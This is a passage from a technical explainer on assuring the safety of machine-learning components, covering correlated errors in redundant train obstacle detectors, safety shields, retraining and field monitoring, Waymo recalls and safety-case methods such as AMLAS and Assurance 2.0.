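Gleirscher and colleagues therefore combine three modules and stop the train as soon as the modules disagree. A dangerous failure now requires all three to miss the same obstacle:

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

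This is almost 300 times better than required. If the channels fail independently, the rate would still be within the SIL 3 limit, at 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, even if each of the six missed 10% of obstacles. However, more channels mean more false alarms, because any channel can stop the train. If each raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train stops unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

A system without a safe state cannot stop every time its redundant channels disagree and may have to follow the majority, which gives much less protection. If three independent channels each miss 4% of obstacles, a system that stops at any disagreement fails only when all three miss the same obstacle, which happens in 0.006% of cases. A system that follows the majority fails when at least two miss it, in 0.47% of cases.

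The error probability of a channel is itself an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues cite reports that neither type of channel currently achieves an error probability below 0.02, and they propose a new test for the neural network. They group the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, so that the network treats all images in a class alike, then draw random obstacle images until every class has occurred. With 100 equally frequent classes, this takes about 519 images on average. They then calculate how many more images they need to find an additional class that the network does not recognise. They consider this more promising than counting errors, but it still requires large samples. If one obstacle in 2,000 belongs to the unrecognised class, the sample needs 6,000 obstacles for a 95% chance of including one from that class.

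### Errors that the modules share

The calculation changes completely if some obstacles are hard for all three modules. Let s be the share of one module's misses that the other two modules also miss. The rate of these common misses is

2/24 × 0.0016 × s = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ × s,

which stays below 10⁻⁷ per hour only if s is below about 0.00075, or 0.075%. Of 10,000 obstacles that one module misses, the other two together may miss no more than seven. A grey car in front of a grey wall could easily be a larger share than this.

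The share of misses that the modules may have in common also depends on how often obstacles occur. If a train met one obstacle in 10,000 hours and degraded images did not count, a single module would fail 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, only slightly above the permitted rate. The three modules could then have more than 60% of their misses in common. However, common misses are most likely in degraded images, because fog affects all the cameras at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the sensors to detect fog, snow and sandstorms from images that show no discernible shapes or only noise, and to trigger an emergency stop. This is plausible for thick fog, but light fog can hide a distant car while leaving the rails visible.

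Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a detector could already be certified for slow freight trains, even with cameras alone. They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 is a formal obstacle, because it accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against the errors of a trained model. They therefore also want to use UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products.

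### Measured correlation between models

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often separately trained neural networks fail together. They used small networks and two standard image datasets, one of handwritten letters and one of animals and vehicles. For each pair of networks, they calculated the correlation ρ of the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images.

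With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 for the letters and about 0.74 for the animals and vehicles. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Different network structures and starting values made hardly any difference. Five separately trained networks were all wrong on about 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about one letter in 400,000.

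If two channels each have the error probability p, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The table shows the result for the freight train's assumed value of p = 0.04.

| Correlation ρ | Both channels miss the obstacle | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 1.2 times |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 7 times |
| 0.58 | 0.024 | 15 times |
| 0.74 | 0.030 | 19 times |

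With a correlation of 0.58 within each module, three otherwise independent modules would fail about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, 11 times the limit. They would meet the limit only if the correlation were below about 0.24. The figures do not transfer directly to the freight train, because Gottschalk and colleagues did not test a network together with conventional image processing. Such a pair may well share fewer errors, but this has to be measured.

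Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different errors. Strong pressure reduced the correlation for the letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Milder pressure improved the joint result of two networks by almost one percentage point.

Different views of an object helped more. When five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, the correlation between their errors was only about 0.25. Still, all five were wrong in about 3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. This supports using different sensors, such as radar in addition to cameras, although rotated digits are only a rough substitute for different sensors.

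Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how certain the two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 among the most certain answers. Some of these errors may come from wrong labels in the data, in which case both networks were right. But neither a monitor that relies on a model's confidence nor a second network of the same kind would catch any that are real.

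More recent work on language models shows a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right in 84.3% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent. It also cites evidence that the errors of more capable models are more strongly correlated. These results come from language models, not obstacle detectors, but they give no reason to expect that better models alone will solve the problem of correlated errors.

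### Testing for independence

The calculation by Gleirscher and colleagues depends on the two channels being independent, so they propose a test for this. For each image, an explanation method identifies the pixels essential to each channel's result. The testers then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two channels' essential pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

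This test does not measure common misses directly. Two good channels should both use the pixels that show the fallen tree, so the test may find a dependence even if their errors are independent. Two channels may also use different parts of an image and still miss the same grey car. Finding no dependence does not prove that there is none, especially if the permitted share is as small as 0.075%.

Counting the obstacles that both channels miss is more informative. If each channel misses 4% of 10,000 obstacles, independent errors should produce about 16 shared misses, while errors with a correlation of 0.58 would produce about 240. Testers would easily notice this difference.

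Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation between channels requires about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Suppose two channels may both miss at most one obstacle in 2,000. If they were known to be independent, each could miss one in 45, and about 165 obstacles without a miss would be enough to test each channel. Proving that their correlation is low enough requires about 5,400 obstacles by the paper's formula, compared with 6,000 for the direct test. For the three modules of the freight train, the direct test would require about 2.5 million obstacles or degraded images without a common miss.

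Theory cannot yet replace testing redundant components together. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes limits on error correlation as desirable even for simple models. Designers can use redundancy to reduce errors, but they should not multiply the components' error probabilities without evidence from common tests. If the measured common error rate is low enough for a modest SIL, they can use that rate directly.

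### A safety shield and a certificate checker for trains

The German research project KI-LOK combined two safeguards for a train in a shunting yard. A neural network searches camera images for signals that require the train to stop or allow it to proceed. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated the train with real outputs from the network.

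The first safeguard, a safety shield, contains a map of the signals. It ignores detections where the map shows no signal, and stops the train if the network finds no signal where the map shows one. The second, a certificate checker, uses conventional methods to look for expected features, such as contours, in the part of the image where the network has found a signal. It rejects the detection if they are missing. The checker can only protect against wrong detections. Unrecognised signs require other measures, according to *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), an earlier study from the project.

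Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination.

| Safety shield | Certificate checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6 |
| No | For all signals | 63.2% | 221 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 248 |
| Yes | Only for signals that permit movement | 80.4% | 247 |
| Yes | For all signals | 63.0% | 217 |

The train without safeguards was perfectly safe only because it stopped almost immediately for a nonexistent stop signal. Both safeguards got it moving, but the combination was almost 20 percentage points less safe than the shield alone. With 500 runs each, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

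The checker caused the problem by rejecting correct detections. Suppose the network correctly recognises a signal that permits movement, and the signal then changes to stop. The shield no longer intervenes, because the network has already detected the expected signal. If the checker rejects the correct detection of the stop signal, the train passes the signal.

The share of safe runs rose to 80.4% when the checker could not reject stop signals, and the difference between this result and that of the shield alone could be due to chance. A monitor should therefore block an output only if the system remains safe without it. For example, it can reject a permission to proceed because the train then stays stopped, but rejecting a stop signal removes a warning.

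The experiment shows that two reasonable safeguards can interfere with each other, so testers have to examine them together. The percentages do not predict the safety of a real train, because Gruteser and colleagues took images from videos of a single line and the project deliberately used a network that sometimes makes mistakes.

In the project's final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (December 2024), Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach write that the checker's contour method distinguished three types of shunting sign in all tests when image quality was sufficient. But it rejected some correct detections when the sign was too small or not well centred, and accepted some wrong ones. Leuschel and colleagues see little prospect of extending the method to other signs and objects. Obstacles, unlike signs, have no fixed shape that a programmer can describe.

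The paper also states that the shield reduces the harm from wrongly rejected detections, because the train can stop where it expects a signal. The simulations do not confirm this. With the checker active for all signals, the share of safe runs was practically the same with and without the shield. The shield would not work for an obstacle detector, because no map shows where obstacles such as fallen trees will be.

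### People as supervisors

Designers often name a human supervisor as the last safeguard. The accident in Tempe showed that being able to intervene is not enough. The supervisor also needs information that does not depend on the model.

The probabilities of operator error and model error can be multiplied only if the errors are independent, a condition that is easy to overlook. The errors are not independent if a remote operator sees only the image from the train's camera, because a low sun then dazzles the operator and the model at the same time. They are also not independent if the operator relies on the model's warnings, because the model cannot warn of an obstacle it has missed.

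Rare errors also make the task almost impossible to practise. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once every 10,000 hours and the detector misses one obstacle in 2,000. An operator who watches one train for 1,600 hours a year would have to intervene on average once every 12,500 years, which is too rarely for anyone to stay alert.

If a safety case gives the operator credit for reducing the failure rate by a factor of ten, the operator may overlook at most one in ten of the obstacles that the AI component misses. Thirty tests without a failure would support this with 95% confidence. But the tests have to be unannounced and spread over ordinary shifts and different operators. If a staged obstacle appears every hour, the operators will watch more attentively than in normal service, and the measured miss rate will be too low.

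People are more useful when they have time to investigate. A maintenance engineer can inspect a brake that a model has classified as worn, as well as some that it has not. After a train has stopped for an unfamiliar object, a remote operator can look at images from several cameras, call the signaller and decide whether the train may continue at walking pace. The operator can still make the wrong decision, but does not have to notice a silent failure within seconds.

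## Reassessment when the model or its surroundings change

An assessor approves one version of a model for one range of conditions, because the evidence covers only that version and those conditions. Test results apply only to the parameters that were tested, and the error rate also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. The IET therefore considers it critical to use an AI system only in environments and contexts for which it has been validated.

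Developers need a controlled record of every part and every change so that they know which version they tested. Engineers call this configuration management. The IET wants the record to cover data, training algorithms, tools and third-party libraries as well as hardware and software. Fitting a new camera lens to the freight train's obstacle detector creates a new configuration, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

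The evidence can go out of date because the surroundings drift, because the developer retrains the model, or because the model learns during use.

| Change | Trigger for reassessment | Evidence that survives | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings drift | An indicator crosses its threshold, or the operator plans a change such as a new route | Inspection of the model, hardware calculations, test results for each condition | Frequency of each condition, overall error rate, tests in new conditions |
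| The developer retrains the model | Every new set of parameters | Hazard analysis, SIL, permitted error rate, evidence for hardware and conventional software | Inspection of the new data and model, all tests of the model, tests together with monitors and redundant channels |
| The model learns during use | Every update in every copy | As for retraining | As for retraining, but separately for each copy and update |

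### Drift in the surroundings

When the surroundings drift, some inputs become more frequent and others rarer. Take again the detector that misses 10% of obstacles in front of a low sun and 0.2% of all others. If the railway fells the trees that shaded the line, the share of obstacles in front of a low sun may rise from 1% to 5%. The overall miss rate then rises from about 0.3% to

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.2% ≈ 0.7%.

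The engineers can calculate this without new tests because both test results are still valid. They do need to test any condition they have never tested, such as snow on a new mountain route.

Drift can also lower the permitted miss rate. If dry summers weaken the trees and obstacles become twice as frequent, the freight train's detector must miss no more than one obstacle in 4,000, instead of one in 2,000. The 6,000 approaches without a miss that supported the old limit still count, but the testers need another 6,000 without a miss.

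### Retraining

If the developers had retrained the detector in the meantime, they would have to run all 12,000 approaches with the new version, because no test result carries over automatically. Formal proofs do not carry over automatically either, nor does the number of obstacles that two redundant channels both miss.

Developers may want to shorten the tests by showing that the new version makes fewer errors on average. In the following invented example, both versions process the same 10,000 test images, each showing a different obstacle.

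| Obstacle | Images | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and branches | 8,000 | 80 | 30 |
| Vehicles | 1,900 | 19 | 15 |
| People | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

A new version of a model can miss half as many obstacles as the old one but five times as many people. This can happen if the developers add a year of ordinary journeys to the training data, with thousands of branches and hardly any people. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 explains in its introduction that additional common observations can steer a model away from behaviour that is rare but real.

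The decline could still be due to chance. Suppose the new version misses the same person as the old one and four others. If both versions were equally good at finding people, each of these four changes could just as easily have been an improvement, and the chance that all four would be for the worse is 1 in 16. The developer has to show that the new version is safe, so this doubt is a reason to test it on more images of people before the release. Before retraining, the developer should set acceptance criteria that include a separate limit and a minimum number of images for each dangerous group.

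### Changes approved in advance

A full new approval after every retraining takes time and may discourage developers from correcting known weaknesses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the significant changes covered by the plan without a new marketing submission for each one (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024.

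*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical devices, lists the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications states what the manufacturer may change.
- The modification protocol specifies how the manufacturer will make and test each change, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
- The impact assessment evaluates the benefits and risks of the changes.

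The FDA thus approves a type of change and a test procedure before the new version exists. The ordinary rules apply to any change that the plan does not describe and to any version that fails one of the acceptance criteria. For example, a plan for retraining a model on scans from more hospitals would not allow the manufacturer to market it for a different disease.

One device updated in this way is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same limits as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly classifies). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. The developers also had to confirm that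 the new version was not inferior to the previous one in patient subgroups.

The comparison of subgroups is the most useful part, because if the previous version performed better than the original limits required, a new version could perform worse and still meet them. How much protection the comparison gives depends on the number of patients in each subgroup and on how large a decline still counts as "not inferior".

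Most manufacturers did not use this option in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised that year (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. These figures do not measure how often manufacturers change a device under a plan or how well the changed devices work.

### Learning during use

*Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on guiding principles for such plans, presents them as a way to benefit from models that learn continuously. The Fibresolve example does not support this, because its model was locked, meaning its parameters stayed fixed between tested updates. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

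This divergence would quickly become unmanageable on a railway. If 1,000 trains each updated their own detector once a day, they would produce 365,000 versions a year, too many to test. A detector that learns from its own results could also reinforce its errors. If it overlooks a fallen tree and then uses the image as an example of a clear track, it becomes more likely to overlook the next one.

These problems support the rule in TR 5469 against learning during use wherever the AI can affect a safety function. The trains can still collect images, which the developers label and use to retrain the model centrally. The developers then assess one fixed version before they install it on all trains.

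### Monitoring in the field

Engineers can notice drift or a bad update only if they observe the system in service. They start with the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and choose a measurable indicator for each assumption that could become false. For the obstacle detector, these could include the number of obstacles per 10,000 hours, the share of obstacles in front of a low sun, the distance at which the detector first reports an obstacle, and the time remote operators take to respond.

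Each indicator needs a threshold that allows for random variation. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, should meet about 500 obstacles a year, or 42 a month. A threshold of 45 a month would cause a false alarm about one month in three, while a threshold of 60 would cause one about once in 19 years. If obstacles became twice as frequent, there would still be a probability of over 99% that the count would reach 60 in the first month.

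Missed obstacles are a poor indicator because they are rare. A detector that just meets its limit of one in 2,000 would miss one obstacle in four years across the fleet. Even if it became ten times worse, it would still have an 8% chance of going a year without a miss. The engineers therefore need earlier signs, such as obstacles that the detector reports late or that only one of two channels finds. They can also count how often the monitors flag unfamiliar images.

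An incident report has to let others reconstruct what the system did and which version was running. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025) asked the driverless car company Waymo for the software version at each incident, the conditions and any involvement of remote staff. For every related modification, it asked for the versions before and after and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old one. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, because the number of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of encounters.

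Finally, someone with the authority to stop operation must decide whether to continue, restrict or withdraw the system. The safety case should state in advance which findings lead to which decision. A system can often be restricted long before it can be corrected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company stopped operating that day at times and in places with a raised risk of such flooding, while it was still developing the final remedy. In May, it paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restriction was too narrow.

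On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban remains in force until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections are effective. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports the ban and also mentions the pause in May.

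### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Another Waymo recall shows how a change to one part of a system can make another part dangerous. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

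Waymo does not state whether it had retrained a model, but retraining can cause the same problem. The feature had existed before without this effect and became dangerous when its inputs changed. After any change, an assessor should therefore ask for new tests of every function that uses the changed output.

Waymo installed the release on most of its cars in mid-September, and its field monitoring identified the first known event on 22 September. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report that a car in Atlanta had driven around a bus close to students who were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November.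 Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gives for Waymo's system, the cars drove about 16 million miles in that time. Keeping them off the road at school times would have reduced the risk much sooner. Austin's school district, Austin ISD (2025), demanded this on 20 November, after counting 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the correction.

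The violations continued after the installation was complete. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That was four more in roughly six weeks of school, compared with the nine expected at the earlier rate. If the rate had not changed, the probability of four or fewer violations would have been about 5%, so the correction probably helped but did not solve the whole problem.

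At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software correction concerned the car's own decision to move on, so it did not protect against a remote worker's wrong answer.

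On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further investigation into whether the recall was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents occurred after the correction. The correction may still have helped, because the period after it was several times longer than the period between the faulty release and the correction. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. But those months included the summer holidays, and the police can issue a citation only if someone records or reports the violation. NHTSA still has to establish what caused the incidents after the correction.

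## The safety case and what standards and regulators require

When an obstacle detector is ready for approval, its developer has a hazard analysis, an inspection report on the data, test results, hardware calculations and a plan for monitoring the system in service. None of these documents is enough by itself to show that the train is safe. The safety case combines them into one argument, in which an assessor can trace every claim to its evidence.

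Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used notation, they split a claim into sub-claims until each one is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Notes beside the claims record the context, the assumptions and the reasons for each split. Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE) is a similar notation.

In both notations, a claim should be a statement that could be false. For example, an assessor can examine the claim "The detector misses at most one obstacle in 2,000" because it is about the detector itself, whereas "We tested the detector thoroughly" describes an activity and can be true of a bad detector.

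### A small safety case for a train

The top claim for the freight train could be that version 4.2 of the obstacle detector fails dangerously at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. It needs a context that specifies one named line, freight trains without staff, speeds up to 120 km/h, and what counts as an obstacle. The claim also depends on the assumption that a train meets an obstacle at most once in 10,000 hours. Five sub-claims support the top claim.

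| Sub-claim | Evidence | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements are correct: the train needs 1,140 metres to stop, and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour are tolerable | Hazard analysis, brake tests, records of obstacles on the line | Do the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration on wet rails? |
| 2. The model misses at most one obstacle in 2,000 | 6,000 staged approaches without a miss, inspection of the data and the model | Do the staged obstacles resemble the real ones? |
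| 3. The hardware fails dangerously at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour | Failure rates of the camera and computer, fault injection | Which faults do the self-tests find? |
| 4. If the camera loses its view, the monitor stops the train in time | Tests with fog and dirt | Does the monitor react within 11 seconds? |
| 5. The first four claims stay true in service | Version records, indicators with thresholds | Who stops the trains if an indicator crosses its threshold? |

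The second and third claims have to add up to the first:

10⁻⁴ × 1/2,000 + 5 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The two shares add up to the whole total, which leaves nothing for failures of the monitor. If the monitor sometimes fails to detect fog, those failures have to fit into the same total, so the developers must reduce one of the two shares. This gap is easy to overlook while the calculations are in separate reports.

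An assessor with limited time should attack the second claim, and in particular the choice of staged obstacles. Suppose 1% of the obstacles on the line are of a kind that the test team never staged, such as sagging overhead wires, and the detector misses one in ten of them. These obstacles alone add

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

to the miss rate, which is twice the model's share. All 6,000 approaches could still have gone perfectly.

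The assessor can compare the staged obstacles with the railway's records of real ones. But if the developers know nothing about how the detector handles unstaged types, they have to assume it misses all of them. They would then need 6,000 recorded obstacles, all of staged types, to show with 95% confidence that unstaged types make up no more than one in 2,000 obstacles. A fleet of 1,000 trains that meets 500 obstacles a year would take 12 years to collect these records. Until then, this link depends partly on judgement, and the developers should say so in the safety case.

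Small doubts also accumulate. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the five claims, with independent doubts about each, is only about 77% sure (0.95⁵) that all five are true.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York have developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a procedure for the part of the safety case that concerns the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes its six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through them for a car that must recognise stop signs. At each stage, the developers fill in a GSN argument template with the details of their system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* counts 34 pieces of evidence for the whole procedure.

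In Stage 1, the developers set the scope by working out what the component must contribute to the safety requirements of the whole car, without yet referring to machine learning. In the example, the component must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of the sign. It must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

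The 95% figure should follow from how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, how many it encounters, the image rate and how the software combines successive images. Paterson and colleagues name these inputs but give no values for them, so nobody can check the figure. A component can also meet a per-image limit and still miss certain signs in every image of them, the same weakness that Pai's aircraft alert revealed.

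In Stage 2, the developers translate these requirements into terms that suit a model. They need at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness. The example uses average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct and the accuracy of their positions. The model must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare.

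This translation loses information. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90 and passes, although it misses 10% of the signs and the first stage permits only 5%. Paterson and colleagues require the developers to justify the threshold, but for the position of the sign they propose to show that a result too poor for the score also violates the 1.2-metre limit. The developers need to show the reverse, that every violation of the limit makes the model fail.

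Stage 3 covers the data. The developers write requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and then assemble separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, concealment and damage to the sign, which makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. The data should include every combination that can occur. Because there were too few images with heavy rain, the example adds synthetic ones.

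The example also shows how developers can appear to meet a data requirement without meeting it. The car is meant for British roads, but the images come from Germany, and the developers remove the signs that do not exist in Britain. An assessor should object that German traffic drives on the right, so the remaining signs often stand on the other side of the road.

In Stage 4, the developers train several candidate models and record the reason for each decision in a log. They test the candidates on the internal test data, choose among those that pass, and explain in the log why the chosen balance between missed signs and false alarms is safer.

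Stage 5 is verification on data that the developers have not used. This data should contain more difficult cases than ordinary traffic does, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Formal proofs can supplement the tests. In an illustrative graph, the score drops below 0.90 when the simulated fog exceeds 0.5 on the verification tool's scale. This result is useful only if someone has determined how thick a real fog on the road corresponds to 0.5.

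In Stage 6, the developers install the model on the car's computer, repeat the verification there and list the assumptions that monitoring has to cover. Some problems appear only at this point. When an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer came into clinical use, its users found that it could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue. This was a new hazard, so the developers had to revise the original hazard analysis. AMLAS allows developers to return to earlier stages in this way throughout the process.

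### The link to the system-level case

The top claim in AMLAS is that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. This claim rests on the assumption that the system's engineers have identified those requirements correctly. The AMLAS argument does not justify this assumption, so Hawkins and colleagues call for a full argument for it in the safety case of the overall system.

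For the freight train, this is the connection between the first claim and the second. If the estimate of how often trains meet obstacles is too low, the connection fails, even though all the evidence about the model remains valid. Other errors can have the same effect. Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to relax the component's requirements if a conventional channel or a human supervisor provides additional protection, but the relaxed requirements will have been too weak from the start if the supervisor is less attentive than expected.

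Hawkins and colleagues name several sources for the acceptable level of risk, including the performance of an existing system, safety standards, and the views of experts and users. An assessor should ask which one the developers used, because "at least as good as a human driver" and "at most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour" may lead to quite different limits for the same detector.

Developers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, to SMIRK's emergency braking and to a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. For the sepsis system, doctors, developers and safety engineers found the first two stages the hardest, because they had to start by agreeing on what an unsafe treatment is. These applications show that teams can carry out the procedure, but they do not measure whether it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to define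 precise metrics, justify the data requirements on safety grounds and monitor whether the evidence stays valid.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues have adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In their version, developers write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of assembling three data sets. In the example they give, a delivery vehicle "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This probably means that at most one mission in ten may end in a collision, but the wording should be clear enough that an assessor does not have to guess.

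### Safety cases for newer kinds of AI

A model that generates text or carries out open-ended tasks is harder to fit into such a scheme. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the conventional safety case is insufficient for these models. Developers discover some abilities only after training or even after release. There is often no agreed correct answer to measure the output against. A supplier may change the model without the company that uses it knowing.

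Lee and colleagues respond with a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, and with reusable templates. A claim can be, for example, that a model lacks a dangerous ability or stays within a certain limit. An argument can be based on a comparison between the new system and the one it replaces, which helps if nobody can define an acceptable error rate. The weakness of such a comparison is that the old system may never have been assessed.

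These problems affect the obstacle detector much less, because whether a tree lies on the track has a correct answer and the developers can freeze the parameters. Only the third problem applies directly, and only if the detector uses a model that runs on a supplier's computers. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on software that evaluates bids for government contracts, so their case study provides no evidence about functions that prevent physical accidents.

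*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that follow spoken or written instructions. The cars use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and text into driving actions and can explain them in words. An instruction such as "reverse" may be harmless in an empty driveway but fatal if a child is standing behind the car.

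Yu and colleagues begin with a hazard analysis that covers nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. They extend it with "safe events", which describe what should happen after a harmless instruction. This leads to two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. The second pattern is important because a car that refuses an instruction to stop can also cause an accident. Yu and colleagues, however, justify it partly on the grounds that the car would otherwise collect penalty points in the simulator.

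The case study uses SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator. The top claim of the safety case is that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use", but the context restricts this claim to the simulator. The published part of the argument sets out the claims someone would have to prove, but it doesn't include a rate at which SimLingo wrongly obeys dangerous instructions.

A more general weakness is that Yu and colleagues' procedure for completing the argument has no step for evidence that contradicts a claim. For each claim at the bottom of the tree, the analyst looks through the system's documents for suitable evidence and attaches it. Yu and colleagues expect this to reveal missing safety requirements.

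### Confirmation bias and recorded objections

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence as support. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers this the main danger of safety cases and argues that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry of 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

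The notation does not prevent this. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) repeats a related criticism from Leveson's 2020 white paper, that GSN helps engineers arrange an argument but gives them little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Some teams draw the diagram only after they have made the decisions it documents.

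One reply is to make objections part of the safety case, as Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby do in Assurance 2.0, an extension of CAE. Anyone can attach an objection, called a defeater, to a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The developers have to refute it or explicitly accept the remaining risk. They also have to justify each step of the argument with a "side claim". For example, if they replace "the train is safe" with "the train meets its requirements", the side claim is that the requirements are complete and correct.

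Applied to the second claim about the freight train, a list of objections could begin as follows.

| Objection | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Several approaches used the same fallen tree | The testers count each tree once and stage further obstacles | Refuted once 6,000 different obstacles are complete |
| The developers saw the test images and adjusted the model | The access log shows that only the independent testers had them | Refuted |
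| The line has obstacles that nobody staged | A comparison with 400 recorded obstacles found no new type | Open, because 400 are too few |

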